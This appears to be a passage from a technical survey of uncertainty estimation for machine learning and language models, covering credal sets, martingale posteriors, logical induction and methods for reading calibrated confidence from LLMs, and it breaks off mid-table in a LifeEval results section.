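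Another simulation shows when the size of the variance matters. A clinic can refer patients with a predicted risk near 50% to a specialist panel. Some of these patients are truly ambiguous, and others belong to hidden subtypes with a risk of 12% or 88%. By the paper's formula, a referral gains about 0.23 for a patient with a hidden subtype and loses 0.06 for an ambiguous one. With methods that corrected only the mean, the clinic could not separate the groups and referred almost nobody. The uncorrected variance ranked the patients correctly but was too small, so when the clinic required a gain of about 0.06 before referring anyone, it referred none of the patients who would have benefited. The corrected variance came close to the best possible result.

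Ciosek and colleagues then used real labels, with 20 workers' votes on each of 300 items about the weather. The task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. With the corrected variance, an auditor found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 30.9 when only the mean was corrected and 49.8 for a perfect ranking. However, Ciosek and colleagues constructed the model's scores so that neither the mean nor the variance was informative by itself. The gap between 46.4 and 30.9 is therefore closer to the most an auditor could gain than to what an auditor would gain with a typical model.

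### When a second answer is hard to get

All the methods that measure the true spread need at least two independent answers to the same question, but many questions have only one. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which occur once per patient. They regard this as a limit of the task itself, since no method can distinguish the two X-ray situations using only single labels. For other tasks, they see good sources of repeated labels. A crowdsourcing project can show each item to several people, and a developer training a small model to copy a large one can sample as many answers as needed from the large one.

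In both settings the answers come from judges, so the true probability is the probability that a judge gives a certain answer. If most radiologists misread a rare fracture, a model that predicts their readings perfectly has a variance of zero but is still wrong about whether the bone is broken. Similarly, a small model trained on a large model's answers learns how far its predictions are from the large model's, but learns nothing about the large model's own errors.

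The answers also have to be independent. Suppose the coins are fair, but the person recording the second toss copies the first result half the time. The chance of a second head after a first is then 0.75, and the formula gives a variance of 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.125, although the true variance is zero. Annotators who see each other's labels would also make predictions look further from the true probabilities than they are. Using two similar patients in place of one patient observed twice causes the opposite error. If the patients share only the information the model already has about them, one outcome doesn't help predict the other, and the estimated variance is zero however much their real risks differ.

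The problem is milder for language models. Ordinary text seldom contains two independent answers to the same question, but a developer can commission them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that collecting pairs for fine-tuning may be easier than rebuilding a large model around another method. They have not yet shown that the method works on large models, and their guarantees depend on calibrated predictions of whole pairs of answers, which are harder to make for longer answers. The method also needs to be supplemented for unfamiliar inputs, because in the one-dimensional test the pair network was overconfident outside the range of its training data.

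An auditor needs far fewer pairs of answers than a developer, because checking a reported variance takes only a sample of cases with two answers each. A hospital could have a second radiologist read a few hundred scans to check whether its model's stated uncertainty about the first reading is accurate. It could not do this for a prediction that a patient will survive an operation, because each operation has only one outcome.

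## Sets of probabilities, simulated data and logical induction

When each question has only one outcome, estimates of uncertainty have to rest on assumptions, which a Bayesian expresses as a prior. Credal sets address the objection that using a single prior implies more knowledge than people have, and martingale posteriors address the objection that priors on a network's weights are hard for anyone to interpret. Logical induction addresses the objection that Bayes' rule assumes a forecaster that has already worked out every consequence of what it knows.

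### Credal sets

A probability of 0.5 fits both a coin known to be fair and one that nobody has tested. A credal set keeps the two cases apart by holding all the distributions that the evidence leaves open, without averaging them into one. The set is convex, meaning that it also contains every weighted average of its members. The lower and upper probabilities of an event $A$ are the smallest and largest values that any member $p$ of the set $\mathcal{P}$ gives it:

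$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(A).$$

For the fair coin, the lower and upper probabilities are both 0.5. For the untested coin, they might be 0.3 and 0.7, or 0 and 1 if the forecaster knows nothing about it.

Using an interval of probabilities instead of a single estimate can change a decision. Suppose accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a human check has a loss of 0.6. If the chance of error is 0.5, accepting the answer has an expected loss of 0.5, so the user accepts it. If the chance is only known to be between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected loss is also between 0.3 and 0.7, so accepting could be better or worse than checking. A user who guards against the worst case compares 0.7 with 0.6 and asks for the check.

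Guarding against the worst case is one way to use the interval, but researchers disagree about which rule is right. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) compares three rules. Suppose two models answer a four-option question, and the credal set contains their two distributions and every mixture of them.

| | A | B | C | D |
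|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Second model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.155 |

Interval dominance drops an option only if its upper probability is below another option's lower probability. The highest lower probability here is C's 0.17, and every option's upper probability is at least 0.18, so interval dominance keeps all four. Maximality drops an option if some other option is more probable under every distribution in the set. C is always more probable than D, so maximality drops D. E-admissibility keeps only the options that have the highest probability under at least one distribution, which leaves A and B. A user who averages the models would answer A.

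Manchingal and colleagues use interval dominance, the most cautious of the three, because it needs only the bounds. They fine-tune several LoRA adapters on the same data with different settings, and the language model answers only when interval dominance rules out all but one option. Otherwise it returns all the remaining options. On multiple-choice questions, three models with 7 to 9 billion weights answered 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. When the experimenters corrupted the text that the questions were about, the models still answered 65% to 71% of the questions, down from about 90%.

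The rule has no threshold to tune, which Manchingal and colleagues count as an advantage, but the number of adapters has a similar effect to a threshold. Adding an adapter can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so intervals never shrink as the ensemble grows. A developer can therefore make the model more cautious by adding adapters, and an auditor can compare interval widths only between ensembles of the same size.

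### Decalibration

Training many models to find the edges of a credal set takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) start from one trained model and calculate how far its probabilities can move before they fit the training data too badly. They measure fit by relative likelihood, which is the probability that a candidate model gives to the training labels divided by the probability that the best-fitting model gives them. A candidate is plausible if this ratio is at least a chosen threshold $\alpha$.

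Take a coin that has landed heads in five of ten tosses. The best-fitting bias is 0.5, and a bias of $p$ has a relative likelihood of

$$\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)^5.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the plausible biases run from about 0.3 to 0.7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, they run from 0.43 to 0.57. The interval needs no prior, and it narrows as data accumulate.

For a classifier, the method adds a constant $t$ to the logit of one class on every input, which is roughly temperature scaling in reverse, since the aim is to make the fit worse. It finds the lowest and highest $t$ that keep the relative likelihood at or above $\alpha$, and then does the same for each of the other classes. On a new input, a class with predicted probability $p$ gets an interval whose ends come from putting those two values of $t$ into

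$$\frac{e^{t}p}{1-p+e^{t}p}.$$

If $t$ can run from −1 to 1, a probability of 0.5 becomes the interval 0.27 to 0.73, and 0.94 becomes 0.85 to 0.98.

The method needs only logits, so Hofman and colleagues could apply it to large pretrained models that they could not retrain. They counted how often the set contained the distribution of human answers on the photographs with more than 50 human labels each. Decalibration balanced this coverage against narrow intervals better than three other methods that build their sets from ensembles or Bayesian networks. It was slightly worse at recognizing unfamiliar images than those methods, which needed up to ten trained models.

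One weakness is that the interval depends only on the predicted probability, since the range of $t$ is the same for every input. Two X-rays with a prediction of 0.5 get the same interval even if one is ambiguous and the network has misread the other. An unfamiliar image that the network classifies with great confidence gets a narrow interval. The interval usefully accounts for the amount of training data, but otherwise it only restates the model's confidence and adds no information about which inputs the model predicts reliably.

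Credal sets do not usually guarantee coverage. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee for numerical predictions by combining a credal set with conformal prediction. The method takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit among the plausible distributions, say 10 and 20, and measures how far the outcomes in a calibration set fall outside limits computed this way. If the conformal threshold is 1.5, the final interval runs from 8.5 to 21.5. The interval is wide where data are scarce, because the credal part is wide there, and it has the usual average coverage. The guarantee applies to the outcome and does not ensure that the credal set contains the true distribution.

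### When learning more widens the set

Evidence normally narrows a credal set, but it can also do the opposite, an effect that the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analyzed in the 1990s under the name dilation. Suppose someone tosses two coins out of sight. One is fair, and the other has a chance of heads $q$ somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 0.5. Now the person reveals only whether the two coins match. They match half the time whatever $q$ is, so

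$$\Pr(\text{fair coin heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5\,q}{0.5} = q.$$

The probability for the fair coin has become the interval 0.3 to 0.7. If the coins differ, it becomes $1-q$, which gives the same interval. The forecaster knows in advance that either report will replace a precise probability with a vague one.

As a result, a cautious user would act oddly. Before the report, a bet that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads has an expected value of 0.05, so the user accepts it. Afterwards its worst-case expected value is −0.15, so the user refuses it whatever the report was, and would have done better not to hear the report. Defenders of credal sets reply that the interval should widen, because the report ties the fair coin to a coin whose bias is unknown. But a Bayesian whose average estimate of $q$ is 0.5 keeps the probability of heads at 0.5 throughout and takes the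 bet, which makes money on average over many such pairs of tosses. For an auditor, the practical problem is that a wider interval doesn't always mean that the model has less information.

### Martingale posteriors

Credal sets use several probability distributions over unknown quantities, such as a model's weights. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) instead put probabilities on the data not yet seen. They argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, since anyone who had seen the whole population could compute its average, or any other feature of it, exactly. Probabilities on unseen data are also easier to judge. For example, a prediction about the next patient is easier to judge than a prior on weights.

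The procedure, predictive resampling, is a simulation.

1. Start from the $n$ observed cases and a model that predicts the next one.
2. Draw a case from that prediction, add it to the data and update the model.
3. Repeat until the simulated data set is so large that the quantity of interest has stopped changing, and record its value.
4. Go back to the observed cases and run the simulation again, perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the recorded values is the martingale posterior.

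For the coin that has landed heads three times in three tosses, one predictive model gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{\text{heads} + 1}{\text{tosses} + 2} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

The prediction rises to 5/6 after a simulated head and falls to 4/6 after a simulated tail. Some runs settle at a bias near 0.9 and others near 0.6, and about 94% of all runs end above 0.5. The distribution of these final values is exactly the Bayesian posterior for a forecaster who began with every bias equally plausible. A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 implies that simulating the future with any Bayesian's own predictions gives back that Bayesian's posterior.

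Fong and colleagues keep the simulation but allow predictive models that are not derived from a prior. The predictions in each run must converge, and a sufficient condition is that they form a martingale, meaning that the expected prediction after the next simulated case equals the present one. The coin model meets this condition, because 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8. A model whose predictions were expected to rise would not meet it. The runs are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel, without the long sampling chains that Bayesian networks need.

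The predictive model still has to supply the assumptions that a prior would otherwise supply. If it used the plain fraction of heads so far, then after three heads and no tails it would predict heads with certainty. Every simulated toss would be a head, and all the runs would end at a bias of 1 with no uncertainty. The added 1 and 2 in the formula prevent this, and they do not come from the data. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) applies the method to sorting data into groups and explicitly allows outside information to enter through the initial prediction. Assumptions are easier to discuss in this form because they concern things that people can observe.

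### Intervals that are too narrow

A predictive model that gets the future wrong also gets the uncertainty wrong. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, show this with a model that estimates an average. Its predictions have the right center, but it believes that future observations have only a fraction $\kappa$ of the true variance $\sigma^2$. Case number $t+1$ moves the running average by the case's distance from that average, divided by $t+1$, so over a long simulation the variance of the final average adds up to

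$$\sum_{t \ge n} \frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{(t+1)^2} \approx \frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The average of a real sample has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If $\kappa$ is ½, the intervals are too short by a factor of √2, and intervals meant to have 95% coverage contain the true average about 83% of the time. In simulations with 100 to 500 observations, they contained it between 77% and 86% of the time.

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate the effect of collecting the data again. They draw 50 data sets from the original with replacement and start 20 simulations from each, instead of starting all 1,000 from the observed data. The resampling alone contributes a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, which is already enough, and the simulations add $\kappa\sigma^2/n$. Coverage in the same tests rose to between 97% and 99.5%.

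The repaired intervals are therefore too wide by design. If the predictive model was already correct, the repair doubles the variance, and intervals labelled 95% contain the truth more than 99% of the time. The intervals widened even more in a harder test, with 250 observations and 200 coefficients to estimate. When the noise was more uneven than the model assumed, the repair raised coverage of the coefficients that mattered from 79% to 92%, but made the intervals almost four times as long. When the model's assumption about the noise was correct, the intervals grew just as much, but coverage rose only from 90.5% to 91.4%. A likely reason for the large increase in length is that a resample of 250 cases contains only about 158 different ones, too few to determine 200 coefficients. The repair worked better with a starting estimate that pushed most coefficients towards zero, raising coverage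 from 70% to 95% with intervals two and a half times as long.

In the test with uneven noise, the exact Bayesian posterior had the same poor coverage as the martingale posterior, so the new framework did not introduce this fault. Bagging does not correct a biased predictive model, because its guarantee concerns the value that the model settles on as real data accumulate. If that value is wrong, bagging only widens the intervals around it.

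### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might reasonably assign a 10% probability to its being a 7. A computer with a formula for π could settle the question without any experiment, given enough time. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. It differs from the case of the small language model described earlier, where pair prediction identified digits of π that the model had simply not memorized.

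Probability theory doesn't allow a 10% probability that the digit is a 7. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is in fact a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect Bayesian must be equally sure of both. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace recognition of the problem back to at least 1950. Earlier proposals applied the rule only after someone had proved the implication, but they didn't settle what the probability should be before then.

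### A market in mathematical statements

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Each day a slow, reliable process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day $n$, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Traders are computer programs that use past and present prices to decide what to buy and sell. The time they take on day $n$ may grow only as a polynomial in $n$.

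A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded, counting every outcome that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) derives the desirable properties of a limited reasoner from this one criterion.

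The criterion forces sensible prices for claims about the digits of π. Suppose the market prices a claim each day that a particular digit is a 7, and the digits are so far out that no efficient program can predict them in time. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait for the answer and sell again. It would collect 30 cents each time and pay out $1 one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. The price must approach 10 cents to remove this opportunity, provided that the digits behave like random ones.

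Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. If it is a theorem that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. So the prices have to be consistent with the logical relations between statements as well as with proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices for any list of theorems. Each day the program merges a growing collection of traders into one large trader, works out how that trader would respond to every possible set of prices, and looks for prices at which the trader could gain almost nothing. The large trader's possible profit on day $n$ is at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, so its total profit can never exceed $1. Suitable prices exist only if traders respond smoothly to them. For a statement that amounts to "this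 statement's price today is below 50 cents", a trader that bought at any price under 50 cents and sold at any other would leave no stable price. A trader that gradually switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. The price of such statements ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can determine whether it is above or below.

### Calibration and self-trust

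Several theorems follow, including one showing that a logical inductor learns patterns before it sees the proofs. If an efficient program generates a series of true statements with longer and longer proofs, the inductor eventually learns to give the nth statement a probability near 1 by day n, no matter how much later the proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

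The calibration theorem applies to a series of statements that an efficient program can write down and that proofs eventually settle. Among the statements to which the inductor gives a probability of about 80%, if the share of true ones approaches a limit, that limit is 80%. The share may not approach a limit, however. Suppose the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every statement in a block says that the same distant digit of π is even, with a different digit for each block. Someone who cannot compute the digits should give each statement 50%. But each block, once complete, makes up about 90% of all the statements so far, so the share of true ones swings between at least 90% and at most 10%. A reliability diagram would make these forecasts look badly calibrated at almost any time, even though they are as good as they can be. An auditor who tests a model on many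 near-copies of a few questions has the same problem.

A forecaster can achieve calibration by giving up information, so a further theorem covers bias. It shows that no efficient method of selecting statements, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, can find a group for which those prices are persistently too high or too low. The theorem requires either that the share of true statements in the group converges, or that the answers to earlier statements arrive before the inductor has to price the next. Being unbiased in this sense is a much stronger property than having a low ECE.

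The theorems on self-trust concern the inductor's view of its own later probabilities. Write $\mathbb{P}_n$ for its probabilities on day $n$, $\mathbb{E}_n$ for its expectations on that day and $m$ for a later day. For a statement $\phi$ far enough along in a series,

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbb{P}_m(\phi)\bigr].$$

The inductor never predicts that its confidence will, on average, rise or fall. It also defers to its later probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it now gives that statement at least 95%, even if its present probability without that assumption is low. These results describe trust between earlier and later versions of one system, and they give outsiders a reason to trust it only to the extent that the calibration theorems do.

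### Why logical induction stays theoretical

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It searches for prices by brute force, and trying 100 possible prices for each of only ten statements would mean $10^{20}$ combinations. It has no way to determine which questions should get more computation. Most seriously, its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A system could therefore give absurd probabilities for its first million days and still meet the criterion, and no finite audit could show whether a system meets it.

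The theory offers a standard for judging probabilities that change through reasoning alone. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot provide one because it needs evidence to condition on.

### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already questioned whether beliefs must change by Bayes' rule, under which a person learns some statement for certain and adjusts everything else to it. His example was a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The glimpse might raise the probability that the cloth is green from 30% to 70% without making the observer certain of anything they could put into words. In radical probabilism, the view he built on such cases, experience or reflection may change probabilities directly, and no belief has to become certain.

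The looser rule still excludes some changes. If a person gives a claim 10% today and fully expects to give it 30% tomorrow, a bookmaker can buy a bet from them at today's price and sell it back tomorrow for a sure profit. The person can avoid this only if today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Someone about to partly calculate a digit may think the calculation has a 20% chance of raising their probability from 10% to 30% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 5%. That is allowed, since 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1, and they need not name any evidence. The same condition keeps predictive resampling stable, and logical inductors come to satisfy it.

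The condition that a probability equal the expected value of its later revision is weak by itself. A person who tossed a coin to decide whether to move from 10% to 5% or 15% would satisfy it, although the change would mean nothing. Logical induction excludes this behavior over many claims because it treats probabilities as market prices and also tests them against proofs. If one claim in ten turned out to be true, a trader could profit both by buying $1 bets on the claims at 5 cents and by selling them at 15 cents.

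### What each method lets a model report

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5. The three methods add different things to that number.

| Method | What the model can report | What the report depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Credal set | The probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 | Which distributions the developer admits, and which decision rule the user applies |
| Martingale posterior | A range for a feature of the whole population, such as the model's error rate | How well the predictive model simulates cases not yet seen |
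| Logical induction | A probability for a statement that the model has not had time to work out, and for its own later probabilities | Unlimited time, since the guarantees hold only in the limit |

Of the three methods, only credal sets allow one to decline to choose between probabilities, but this leads to dilation and the dispute over decision rules. A martingale posterior suits an auditor who has checked a few hundred answers and wants to know the error rate on all the answers, with the unchecked ones treated as missing data. Neither method represents uncertainty that more computation would remove.

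Language models that reason before they answer have much of that uncertainty, and developers can train them to reason about their confidence too. They cannot feasibly run a logical inductor, but an auditor can borrow its condition on expected changes. Suppose a model states the probability that its final answer will be right, once before reasoning and once after, on a thousand questions. If the average rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the early figures were predictably lower than the later ones, and the auditor can establish this without knowing any of the correct answers. Equal averages would show much less, because a model that stated 0.725 every time would also pass.

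## Reading confidence from language models

To compare a language model's confidence before and after it reasons, an auditor first needs a probability from the model. An image classifier gives a probability for every label, but a language model gives one for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), which is not the probability that the finished answer is right. There are four common ways to estimate that probability: using the token probabilities, checking whether repeated answers agree, asking the model how sure it is, and training a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

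### Many wordings for one answer

Suppose a user asks where Marie Curie was born. "Warsaw", "She was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw, Poland" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them. Each wording can therefore have a low probability even if the model names Warsaw every time. Long answers also have low probabilities, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a text with a probability of about 0.35.

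A high token probability can be just as misleading. If a model has wrongly written that Curie "was born in Paris, the capital of", it will give the next word, "France", a probability close to 1 because that word correctly completes the phrase, not because Curie was born there.

### Token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, since the answer is a single letter. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.54, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09, dividing A's probability by the total of 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.6 in A. This doesn't require running the model again. An option's position can raise its probability, so Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, asked every question once for each rotation of the options and averaged the results.

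For free text, a developer can turn the model's answer into a new question. The model sees the original question and its own answer, and has to judge whether the answer is true or false. The confidence, usually called P(True), is

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

This method takes one extra short run and works for an answer of any length. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used it in 2022, in early work suggesting that language models could judge their own answers fairly well. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) cites a less encouraging result that soon followed, in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, where training on human feedback had made the model less well calibrated.

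Some providers do not release token probabilities, and written reasoning distorts them. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it gives the answer C a probability close to 1, however doubtful its reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They were able to compare token probabilities with the confidence stated in words for three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were often slightly less well calibrated.

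### Agreement among samples

Agreement methods estimate a model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measuring how much the answers vary. A model that names Warsaw all ten times seems more confident than one that names four different cities in ten attempts. These methods use only the text of the answers, but they require a way to decide which answers mean the same thing.

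Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by sorting answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Suppose five attempts at the question about Curie produce these answers:

| Attempt | Answer | Comparison with earlier answers | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Warsaw" | None to compare | 1 |
| 2 | "She was born in Warsaw" | Entails "Warsaw" and follows from it | 1 |
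| 3 | "In Poland" | Follows from "Warsaw" but does not entail it | 2 |
| 4 | "Warsaw, Poland" | Entails "Warsaw" and follows from it | 1 |
| 5 | "Paris" | Contradicts all of them | 3 |

The clusters hold 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the answers. Using these shares as probabilities, the semantic entropy is

$$-\bigl(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.2\log_2 0.2\bigr) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

Without clustering, the five different wordings would give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers. A looser rule that put "In Poland" with "Warsaw" would give 0.72 bits. The result depends heavily on the clustering, and the program that judges entailment can make mistakes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* uses a language model instead of the original entailment classifier.

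Entropy is not a probability of being correct. A simpler score, the share of samples that match the answer in question, runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.6 for Warsaw here. But treating that share as the model's confidence assumes that the model produces answers in proportion to how strongly it believes them, which Matta and colleagues point out is usually left unsaid. Changing the sampling temperature alone can make this assumption false. A model that chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 will choose the leading one 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, although its knowledge is the same.

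Agreement fails more seriously when the model repeats a mistake. If the training data often give the wrong birthplace, all ten answers may agree on it. Measuring agreement also takes a lot of compute, since researchers commonly sample ten or more full answers. The resulting scores are coarse, because ten samples allow only shares of 0.1, 0.2 and so on. *Evaluation Pitfalls* (a possible short form of the title) shows that coarse scores can distort comparisons between methods.

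*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports tests in which agreement went from the best method to the worst depending on how the evaluators filled in the accuracy curve between the few available thresholds.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100%, which adds only a few tokens and works with any model a user can prompt. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that for models trained on human feedback, the stated probability was often better calibrated than the token probabilities.

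Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, as people do. Michael and colleagues found that chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, and models trained to reason before answering did so in 61%. One remedy is to average the numbers a model might state, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model would write "80" with probability 0.6, "90" with 0.3 and "70" with 0.1, the weighted average is 82. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* found that this method ranked answers best in its tests without extra computation, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

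Reported confidence that hardly varies is a worse failure. Matta and colleagues had a reasoning model with 30 billion weights answer 1,500 short factual questions 16 times each, and asked for its confidence in every answer. The model reported near certainty in whichever answer it had just given, so for a typical question its confidences in its different answers added up to about 6, although at most one could be right.

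### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. It learns from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

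In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) built a probe that tracks how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer. Its inputs include the size of each layer's update, how sharply the direction turns and whether a layer works against the final result. They tested it on nine open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They measured the average error rate among the answers kept as the cut-off moves from the single most confident answer to all of them.

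Compared with token probabilities, the probe lowered this rate by 10 to 21 percentage points for every model on questions about document summaries. On reading comprehension, the rate changed by less than one point, and three models did slightly worse with the probe. The gains were largest where token probabilities had been poor.

Despite the paper's title, that measure tests only the ranking. The training method also gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, such a probe would assign an error probability near 50% to an answer that has a 10% chance of being wrong. An auditor would have to recalibrate the output before using it as a probability.

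Long reasoning seems to make confidence harder to estimate. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared more than ten methods based on internal representations. The best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) came from different methods. More complex designs did not reliably beat simpler ones.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per answer | Typical failure |
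|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | None, or one short run for P(True) | Close to 1 once written reasoning has settled on an answer |
| Agreement among samples | The text, and a judge of whether answers match | Often ten or more full answers | High when the model repeats a mistake |
| Stated confidence | The text | A few tokens | Round numbers, sometimes always near 100% |
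| Probe | Internal activations and marked answers | Almost none after training | Good ranking with poor calibration |

### Combining the signals

In the test by Matta and colleagues, agreement among 16 samples had an AUROC of 0.825, far above the 0.596 for P(True) and 0.559 for stated confidence. Its calibration error, measured with a version of ECE that squares the gaps, was 0.251, while the other two had errors of 0.7 or more. The questions were hard for the fairly small model tested, and stated confidence does much better in some of the larger models described below.

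Even the agreement score did not behave like a probability. Matta and colleagues asked two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and then asked only the second step, with the director's name supplied. The shorter question cannot be harder, yet the model's agreement was lower on it in 31% of cases. Some of these reversals must be noise, because agreement measured on 16 samples can easily be off by 0.1. Stated confidence reversed in only 4.9% of cases, mainly because it was close to 100% on both questions.

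None of the four methods guarantees calibration, so a developer with marked answers can use their scores as inputs to a new estimate. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained on one or more of these scores, together with the model's record on the most similar earlier questions. A stated 90% on a tax question is less credible if the model got seven of the ten most similar questions wrong. The combined estimate consistently beat the scores on their own, although the best type of classifier varied by task.

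### Confidence in a response and in a question

When a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, its confidence can refer to either the probability that a particular answer is right or the share of all its possible answers to the question that would be right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) calls agreement with the first target response calibration and agreement with the second capability calibration. The two targets are the same for an image classifier that always gives the same image the same label.

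Write $\mu$ for the expected success rate on a question, $s$ for the stated confidence and $C$ for the correctness of one sampled answer, which is 1 or 0. If $s$ is fixed before sampling, the two Brier scores are related by

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr]}_{\text{response}} = \underbrace{(s-\mu)^2}_{\text{capability}} + \mu(1-\mu).$$

Suppose the model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts. A confidence of 0.7 gets a perfect capability score of 0, but a response score of 0.21. A confidence of 0.9 gets 0.04 and 0.25. The response score is always 0.21 higher because the model's answers vary randomly between attempts. A perfect judge of single responses would give 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one.

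The expected success rate $\mu$ is more useful for deciding how many attempts to make. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, so a problem with a 10% success rate has an 81% chance of being solved within 16 attempts. Someone who saw only one failed attempt might give up on the problem.

Yang and colleagues compared a probe trained on success rates with an "oracle" that based its predictions on whether one sampled answer was right. They tested both on 500 mathematics problems, predicting whether the model Qwen3-8B would succeed within 64 attempts. The probe had a mean squared error of 0.013, and the oracle had 0.154. The oracle is a weak baseline, since nobody would use the result of one attempt to plan 64, but the comparison shows how little a single result reveals about the success rate.

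An auditor deciding whether to accept a single answer needs a confidence estimate for that specific answer, and ordinary tests may not show whether a method provides one. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates an estimator that uses the success rate on each question as its confidence and ignores the answer. Its ECE is close to zero, and its AUROC is 0.83 because it separates easy questions from hard ones. Yet it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Most of the ten real methods tested on 11 models had a milder form of this fault, and their confidence changed too little when the meaning of the answer changed.

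### LifeEval

An evaluator usually sees only whether an answer was right, so checking whether a stated confidence of 70% is accurate takes many answers. Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, in which the correct probability is known for every question. The evaluator tells the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables give the actual probability for that guess. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing anything else.

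A preregistered study tested 11 models on LifeEval and five existing sets of questions. Across all six sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. These averages depend on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident about logic puzzles and about spotting false answers, but nearly all were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which they found easy.

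The same pattern appears within LifeEval:

| Margin | Average confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
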